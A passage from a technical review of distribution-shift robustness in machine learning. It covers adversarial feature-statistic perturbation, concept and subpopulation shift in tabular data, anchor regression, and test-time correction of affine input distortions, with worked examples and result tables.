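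This comparison used the same generator for the training images and the test, which favours model-based training just as the 2020 test favoured FedRobust. The certificates are also only as reliable as the generator. Robey points out that a failed proof at least produces a concrete image that a person can inspect to judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

### Worst-case scaling and offset of feature channels

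A network's own features offer another way to describe changes that have no formula. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of channels, and the mean and spread of a channel over many pictures partly reflect style, such as colour and texture. Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, let an adversary alter these two statistics. With $h$ for a value in channel $c$ and $\mu_c$ for the channel's mean over the batch, their adversarial batch normalization amounts to

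$$h \;\to\; (1 + a_c)(h - \mu_c) + (1 + b_c)\,\mu_c, \qquad |a_c| \le \varepsilon,\;\; |b_c| \le \varepsilon.$$

The adversary finds $a_c$ and $b_c$ by projected gradient ascent, and the later layers then train on the altered features. If a channel has mean 2 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a value of 3 can become anything from 2.4 to 3.6. Shu and colleagues express the change relative to the mean so that one limit suits all channels. This also means the adversary can't shift a channel whose mean is zero.

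This can be written as $(1 + a_c)\,h + (b_c - a_c)\,\mu_c$, which is an affine map with a diagonal matrix. All pictures in the batch share the same map, so the adversary is similar to FLRA's but acts on a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It has two parameters per channel, or 1,024 for a layer with 512 channels. Because the limit applies to each channel separately, the adversary can change all of them by 20% at once. When Shu and colleagues turned the altered features back into pictures, the colours, textures and edges had changed but the objects were still recognisable.

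The next convolution can absorb a single map applied to all the data, apart from edge effects, just as with maps of the input. After ordinary training, the adversary's gain must therefore come from differences between batches or from larger steps.

Later methods differ in whether images share a change and how that change is chosen. AdvStyle computes each image's statistics separately, so the images no longer share one map. It reverses the sign of the gradient for the adversary's parameters, so that one backward pass improves the model and strengthens the adversary, much like a single step of FedRobust. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws each image's channel means and spreads at random, based on how much they vary within the batch, instead of using the worst case.

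*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) again concerns changes at the level of a source. In cell screening, images from different experimental runs differ for technical reasons unrelated to the treatment. The method perturbs the channel statistics that represent a run and trains the classifier to distinguish the treatments despite the change. Each run corresponds to a camera in the original problem, and each image is labelled with its run.

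## What the training buys under natural distribution shift

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in eight ways on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, which contain new photographs of the same ten classes, without synthetic changes. These sets differ from the original in the choice of pictures. They also tested the classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five strengths.

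Each robust model is a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs (passes over the data) on unchanged images, then for 50 more against its adversary. The table shows accuracy in percent for ordinary training, standard adversarial training and the paper's two new methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Mildest corruptions | Strongest corruptions | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
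| Ordinary | 93.1 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 91.5 | 68.4 | 81.9 |
| Standard adversarial | 90.1 | 80.3 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 70.1 | 79.9 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 89.3 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 74.0 | 82.8 |

Ordinary training beat all seven robust methods on the two natural test sets. The two new methods beat the five older ones, which the paper presents as evidence of genuine generalization. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 pictures, so an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The gap of a third of a point between the two new methods could easily be chance, but ordinary training's lead of 4.6 points over the better one is much too large to be.

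Most of the gap arises because the robust models start with higher error rates, and each new test set multiplies every model's error rate by nearly the same factor. On CIFAR-10.1, the error rate of ordinary training rises from 6.9% to 12.9%, a factor of 1.9, while the error rates of the three robust methods in the table rise by factors of 2.0 to 2.1. On CIFAR-10.2, all four factors are between 2.3 and 2.5.

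Corruptions give a different result. Averaged over all strengths, they multiply the errors of ordinary training by 2.6 and those of the robust methods by only about 2.0. Ordinary training is the most accurate at the two mildest strengths, but the new methods overtake it at the third and lead by about six points at the fifth. This gain comes with a 1.7-point drop in accuracy on unchanged pictures, although the paper says it sacrifices no ordinary accuracy. The averages combine noise, which is not affine, with corruptions that are affine or nearly so, such as contrast, brightness and most kinds of blur.

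These adversaries are not restricted to affine maps, so the table is only indirect evidence about FedRobust. Standard adversarial training protects against every affine map that moves each picture by less than the training radius, but this protection did not help with the new photographs. That is unsurprising if the new photographs differ in content, because changing the contrast cannot turn a common view of a truck into an unusual one. The loss of accuracy may not carry over to affine training, though. A shared affine adversary is weaker than one that changes each picture separately, and with a single source and a high penalty, training against it can produce a model that ordinary training could have found. Affine training would therefore most likely score close to ordinary training on CIFAR-10.1.

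In an older and much broader comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) similarly found that robustness to synthetic shifts was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. They fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on the ordinary test set, and credited a method only for accuracy above that line. By this standard, only training on more diverse data helped against several natural shifts.

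Large pretrained models have raised accuracy under shift, but their accuracy still drops when the data shifts. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks pretrained on many tables, and all of them did worse on shifted data. The drop was largest for a socioeconomic shift in data on children's lead exposure and smallest for a geographic shift in voting data. Models pretrained on real tables tended to do better on shifted data than those pretrained on artificial tables, but their drop was no smaller.

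### When the same input calls for a different answer

In tables of people, loans or patients, the usual problem is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. This breaks affine training's assumption that labels stay the same. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that concept shift was the most common kind. A longer version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), includes 169 pairs of source and target data between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 80% of these pairs, concept shift accounted for most of the drop.

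The relationship between inputs and labels changes less in images than in tables, because people label images consistently, whereas tables often lack variables that matter. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives this as the reason research on images has concentrated on shifts in the inputs. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) use food stamps as an example of a change in the relationship. American states have different eligibility rules, so of two identical households in different states, one can qualify while the other doesn't.

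An affine adversary can imitate only rule changes that are equivalent to moving the inputs. Suppose a household qualifies if its income is below a limit, and another state sets the limit 20% higher. The effect is the same as if every household's income had grown by 20% while its label stayed the same, which is a scaling map. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, training against that map can at best produce a compromise, while a model that takes the state as an input can be right in both. If a state starts to count savings and the table has no savings column, no map of the existing columns reproduces the change.

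Reddy and colleagues attribute much natural shift to hidden confounders, variables that influence both the inputs and the label but are missing from the data. These can badly mislead a model. For example, suppose two sources have hidden values $u = 0$ and $u = 2$, the input $x$ varies around $u$ with variance 1, and $y = x - 3u$. Within each source, $y$ rises by 1 when $x$ rises by 1. But a line fitted to the pooled data has slope −0.5, because the source with larger inputs has much lower labels. In a third source with $u = 4$, the pooled model predicts −3.5 for a typical input of 4, but the correct value is −8.

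In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression learned a slope with the wrong sign. So did invariant risk minimization and group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst source. All three methods fit a single relation between $x$ and $y$ to all the sources, and in the example above the only relation that suits them all is poor.

Describing the source to the model helped. Reddy and colleagues added summary statistics of each source's inputs, such as the mean, the standard deviation and quantiles. In the example, the mean input $m$ equals $u$, so a model that receives $m$ can learn $y = x - 3m$ and predict exactly −8 in the third source. Computing $m$ requires inputs from the new source, but no labels. In the simulation, adding the statistics restored the right sign but left sizeable errors. Adding a measured variable that carried information about the confounder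 worked better.

This helps explain why, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes, robust methods such as DRO, rebalancing and invariant learning often underperform on real tabular data. Reddy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available column did better than models restricted to the causes of the outcome, on both familiar and shifted data. The additional columns may have stood in for unrecorded variables.

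### A different mix of groups

A population can also change without any individual changing. For example, a clinic's patients might be half young and half old this year and 90% old the next, but each patient would still look the same as before and need the same diagnosis.

No affine map of the inputs can produce this shift in proportions. If a distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 4, an affine map can move the two points anywhere, but each keeps half the mass unless the map merges them. An adversary that changes the weights of examples can produce a 90–10 mix.

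The difference between groups can be large. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports average and worst-case scores on five datasets. The table shows the results, averaged over the datasets, for methods not specifically designed for robustness.

| Method | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
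| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| TabICL (pretrained foundation model) | 73.6 | 47.5 |

If the group with the worst score became the majority, a model's overall score would fall towards the worst-group score in the right-hand column. Pretraining narrows the gap between the two columns by only about 1.4 points, from 27.5 for the small network to 26.0 for TabICL. Reweighting is the natural defence, but Hu and colleagues showed that in classification it often produces the same model as ordinary training.

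### Changes that are curved or random

Some changes do act on the inputs and keep the labels, yet are not affine. The tone adjustment in phone cameras, which mattered so much in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, brightens shadows more than highlights. As a simple stand-in, let every brightness $x$ between 0 and 1 become $\sqrt{x}$. If all brightness values are equally common, the closest affine map is

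$$x \;\to\; 0.8\,x + 0.27.$$

The curve changes pixels by 0.183 on average (root mean square). The affine map reproduces the curve to within 0.047, or 12 of 255 grey steps, so about three-quarters of the change is affine. The remaining difference is mostly in the shadows, because the curve leaves black unchanged while the affine map turns it into a dark grey of 0.27.

A model that withstands this affine map should therefore cope fairly well with the curve. But the map is far outside the limits that Reisizadeh and colleagues used in their tests. On their pixel scale from −1 to 1, it reduces contrast by 20% and adds 0.33 to every value. These changes are 28 times the limit for the matrix and 18 times the limit for the offset. The curve is a problem for the 2020 norm ball mainly because it is large, and less because it is nonlinear.

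No shared map can reproduce noise, because noise changes from picture to picture. An adversary that alters each picture separately is a better model of noise, which may be part of the reason the robust methods in the CIFAR-10 table did well at the strongest corruptions. Overexposure is an even harder problem, because once a camera has turned all bright values into the same white, the detail is gone and a robust model can only rely on the rest of the picture.

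### A shift in a direction absent from training

A shift can have the form that the training assumes but be in a direction that the training data didn't cover. For example, the training data may come from hospitals whose patients differ in age, while the next hospital's patients differ in weight. Statisticians have worked out this case for linear models and shifts that are offsets, starting from a method called anchor regression.

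An anchor is a variable that records the circumstances of an observation, such as the period, the experiment or the batch, and that nothing else in the model influences. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use it to get predictions that stay accurate when the circumstances change. If the anchor is simply the label of the source, and the data are centred, the method minimizes

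$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + (\gamma - 1)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\mathbb{E}_i[r]\big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the residual, $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over source $i$, and all $n$ sources have equal size. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes models whose predictions are too high on average in one source and too low in another.

FLRA contains nearly the same penalty. For squared loss and a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient with respect to the input is $g = 2rw$. The offset part of FLRA's first-order penalty, $\|\mathbb{E}_i[g]\|^2/(4\lambda)$, is therefore

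$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{\lambda}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_i[r]\big)^2.$$

To first order, FLRA with offsets alone acts like anchor regression with $\gamma = 1 + \|w\|^2/\lambda$. For $\|w\| = 2$ and $\lambda = 16$, $\gamma$ is 1.25, only slightly above the value of 1 that gives ordinary least squares.

Anchor regression minimizes the worst loss over a class of shifts, and *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that each value of $\gamma$ corresponds exactly to one such class. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), which applies the method to hospital data, describes the class as shifts like those between the training sources, but larger. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) presents protecting against only a limited class of shifts as an advantage, because a model that uses only the causes of the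 outcome can withstand arbitrarily large shifts in the inputs but often predicts poorly when shifts are moderate.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, asked what happens when the shift leaves this class. In their model, source $i$ produces

$$x = a_i + \eta, \qquad y = \beta^\top x + \xi.$$

The shift $a_i$ differs between sources, but the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have the same joint distribution in every source and may be correlated. When a shift moves the inputs by $a$, the labels move by $\beta^\top a$. The offset in affine training leaves the labels unchanged, which is the special case $\beta = 0$. In that case, $x$ predicts $y$ only through the correlation between $\eta$ and $\xi$.

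Training data reveal $\beta$ only along directions in which the sources differ. If all the hospitals differ in age alone, nobody can tell how the outcome moves when weight shifts, because the correlation between weight and outcome within a hospital may come from a confounder. Let the columns of $R$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the new directions, let $\gamma'$ be the largest mean square shift along any of them, and let $C$ be the greatest possible length of the unknown part of $\beta$. Kostin and colleagues proved that new shifts add up to

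$$\gamma'\,\big(C + \|R^\top w\|\big)^2$$

to the loss. The second term in the bracket is how much the model relies on the new directions, and the first is how much the labels may move by themselves. In the worst case the two push the prediction and the label in opposite directions.

Suppose $C = 1$ and the model's weights along the new directions have length 0.5. The added loss is then $2.25\,\gamma'$. Ignoring these directions reduces it to $\gamma'$, and no training method can reduce it further. Kostin and colleagues showed that ignoring them is optimal once $\gamma'$ exceeds a threshold. For smaller shifts, the best model partly uses them because they help prediction when no shift occurs. Anchor regression is optimal only in the limit as new shifts shrink to zero. If the test data shift only in new directions, the loss of anchor regression grows at the same rate as the loss of ordinary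 least squares.

This result is partly reassuring for affine training. When labels stay fixed, $\beta$ and therefore $C$ are zero, and the added loss is $\gamma'\|R^\top w\|^2$, the ridge term from the linear example restricted to the new directions. A hard limit on the length of $\delta$ covers all directions equally, including those in which the training sources never differed, so it protects where anchor regression does not. But it also shrinks weights in directions that will never shift. A fixed penalty $\lambda$ can lose the protection, as it did in the linear example. When labels move with the inputs, the unavoidable part of the added loss, $\gamma' C^2$, remains regardless of the adversary used in training.

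Kostin and colleagues tested the theory on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which experimenters had disabled one of those three predictor genes. At test time, a growing share of the cells came from experiments that had disabled one of the other two.

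Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test data contained no unfamiliar experiments, but did worse than ordinary least squares when it contained any. Their errors also grew considerably as the shift got stronger, while those of a predictor designed for unseen directions stayed fairly stable. That predictor is provably optimal only under the linear model, which real cells are unlikely to follow exactly, so its success here is stronger evidence than success in a simulation would be.

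### Shifts larger than the training radius

A guarantee for all shifts within a radius can fail abruptly outside it. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* for a method that carries an intervention's estimated effect from one population to another. The method trains a linear map against the worst target population within a radius of the source. It then computes an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true effect for every target within that radius.

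In one test, Felekis and colleagues used a simulated model of lung cancer with six variables, including smoking and genetic risk. They drew 100 target populations with shifts of size 0.5 and computed two intervals for each effect, a wide one valid for many kinds of quantity and a narrow one valid only for averages.

| Training radius | Narrow interval | Wide interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Covered 30% of targets | Covered the targets |
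| 0.5 | Covered all targets | Too wide to be informative |
| 1.0 | Too wide to be informative | Too wide to be informative |

"Too wide" means more than ten times the typical size of the quantity. At the smallest radius, the narrow interval was 8 to 17 times narrower than the wide one, but it was wrong for most targets. The range of useful radii was small, because 0.2 was too low and 1.0 was too high for a shift of 0.5.

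A large radius also harms accuracy. In another simulation, with three variables, Felekis and colleagues measured the squared distance between the population that the map predicted and the actual target. For small shifts of 0.2, leaving the source data unchanged gave an error of 0.04, training with a radius of 0.2 gave 0.07, and training with a radius of 4 gave 20.5. For large shifts of size 4, the unchanged data gave 68.8. Training with a radius of 1 reduced this to 66.4, but a radius of 4, which matched the shift, raised it to 73.6. The worst shift of size 4 points in one direction, but the simulated targets shifted in many, so training against the worst shift did not reduce the average error.

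Choosing the radius from data can go wrong. Felekis and colleagues also analysed streams near Portland to study how tree cover affects dissolved oxygen. They had 247 observations from several streams and 100 from the target, Fanno Creek. They picked the radius at which the transported source data best matched the Fanno Creek observations. This was 0.2, the smallest they tried, and the resulting interval was narrow and missed the true value for all four levels of tree cover. The interval covered all four from a radius of 2, the first value they tried above the actual size of the shift, 1.17. Only an environmental variable had shifted, and the 100 observations include it, so measuring its distance from the source directly would have given a suitable radius.

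Some robustness extends past the training range. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pole on a cart in a simulator, with an adversary that could change the pole's mass and length but not gravity. The ordinary controller lasted an average of 186 out of 1,000 steps under the original conditions and 158 under stronger gravity. The controller trained against the convex-network adversary lasted 829 and 473 steps, respectively. It also did far better than the ordinary controller with poles that were heavier or shorter than any in training.

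Part of this advantage probably comes from better training rather than robustness, since the ordinary controller failed early even under the original conditions. The robust methods also trained on both the original and altered environments, which doubled the number of environments per update. Stronger gravity reduced the ordinary controller's steps by 15% and the robust controller's by 43%. Still, the robust controller was much better in every condition, unlike the robust classifiers on CIFAR-10.1. Its adversary varied two physical quantities that directly affect the task, and stronger gravity changes the pole's motion in related ways.

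### Undoing the shift

If pictures from the new camera are available, even without labels, another approach is to estimate the distortion and reverse it. Let the training inputs have mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$, and the new ones $\mu_t$ and $\Sigma_t$. If the new inputs are $\Lambda x + \delta$, then

$$\mu_t = \Lambda\mu_s + \delta, \qquad \Sigma_t = \Lambda\,\Sigma_s\,\Lambda^\top.$$

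When $\Lambda$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and $\Sigma_s$ is invertible, these equations have exactly one solution:

$$\Lambda = \Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}, \qquad \delta = \mu_t - \Lambda\mu_s.$$

If $\Lambda$ is also invertible, the model can then classify $\Lambda^{-1}(x' - \delta)$ in place of each new input $x'$.

For a single brightness value, the formula uses only means and standard deviations. If the training pictures have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and the new ones have mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.3, then $\Lambda = 0.3/0.2 = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.7 - 1.5 \cdot 0.5 = -0.05$. A new value of 0.85 corresponds to an original value of $(0.85 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.6$.

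The same statistics also fit $\Lambda = -1.5$ and $\delta = 1.45$, which would make the new pictures photographic negatives. In higher dimensions, the ambiguity is much larger. For any rotation or reflection $Q$, the matrix

$$\Lambda\,\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,Q\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$$

leads to the same new covariance, so mean and covariance cannot reveal $Q$. The symmetric solution is the Brenier map between normal distributions with these statistics, so choosing it amounts to assuming that the camera moved the data as little as possible. The assumption is right for contrast and white balance but wrong for a shear. Finer features of the distribution, such as its skewness, or a few labelled examples could settle some of the remaining cases.

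The full formula is impractical for whole pictures, because the covariance of CIFAR-10 pictures has 4.7 million distinct entries and any batch of 3,072 pictures or fewer gives a matrix that is not invertible. Estimating a few specific parameters, such as a uniform brightness offset, takes much less data. By the earlier estimates, the mean brightness of a picture has a standard deviation of about 0.27 on the scale from −1 to 1, so averaging 100 pictures gives the offset to within about 0.027, or 3.5 grey steps. Averaging about 230 pictures gives it to within 0.018, the largest uniform offset inside the norm ball of the 2020 tests. The estimate is just as accurate for an offset ten times larger, as long as few pixels reach black or white.

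Networks with batch normalization can make part of this correction without explicitly estimating the map. A batch normalization layer can cancel uniform changes of contrast and brightness during training, but not afterwards, when it uses stored averages. If the deployed network instead uses the mean and standard deviation of the new batch, the layer can cancel these changes again. This doesn't require labels, an adversary or retraining, but it can't restore pixels that have reached black or white.

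Correction relies on the new batch having the same mix of content as the training data. Suppose a single input separates two equally common classes, centred at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 each. A threshold at 0 gives an error rate of 2.3%. If the lower class makes up 90% of the new data and nothing else changes, the mean falls to −0.8, and matching the old mean and standard deviation moves the effective threshold to −0.8 as well. The error rate rises to 31%, whereas without correction it would have stayed at 2.3%. The same problem arises with a phone whose owner takes photos mostly at night, because the batch is dark for reasons unrelated to the lens.

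Hidden confounders cause a related failure. In the earlier example with $y = x - 3u$, subtracting each source's mean removes the information about $u$ that the model needs. A model trained on the centred inputs overpredicts every label in the third source by 6, while a model that receives the mean as an additional input predicts them exactly. It makes sense to subtract a batch's statistics when they describe the instrument, but to feed them to the model when they describe the population.

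Unlabelled inputs can't reveal a change in the labelling rule if they look the same as before. This limits methods such as TENT, which adjusts a network's normalization layers on test data to make its predictions more confident. *Data Curation Matters* reports that such methods struggle on tables and points to FTAT, a newer method for tables designed to handle changes in both the inputs and the labelling rule. The work on language-model embeddings instead adds written context about each domain, which can stand in for missing variables.

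Correction and worst-case training can also work together. Kostin and colleagues note that robust training can use a bound on the shift derived from unlabelled test inputs instead of a guessed one. A designer could also correct the brightness first and train only against the remaining error. With 100 pictures per camera, a limit of 0.054 on a uniform offset would cover two standard errors. The adversary used in training would then be far weaker than one that has to cover every possible camera.

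Sometimes no suitable batch exists. A new phone's first picture has no others to be grouped with, and a website may receive single pictures from thousands of unknown devices, so the pooled statistics describe none of the devices. A manufacturer may also have to finalize and test a model before anyone has used the sensor in the field. In the first two cases, a device with enough computing power can still search over transformed versions of one picture, as Singhal and colleagues do. In the last case, the designer has to choose the range of distortions in advance, from the sensor's specifications or from measurements on similar devices.
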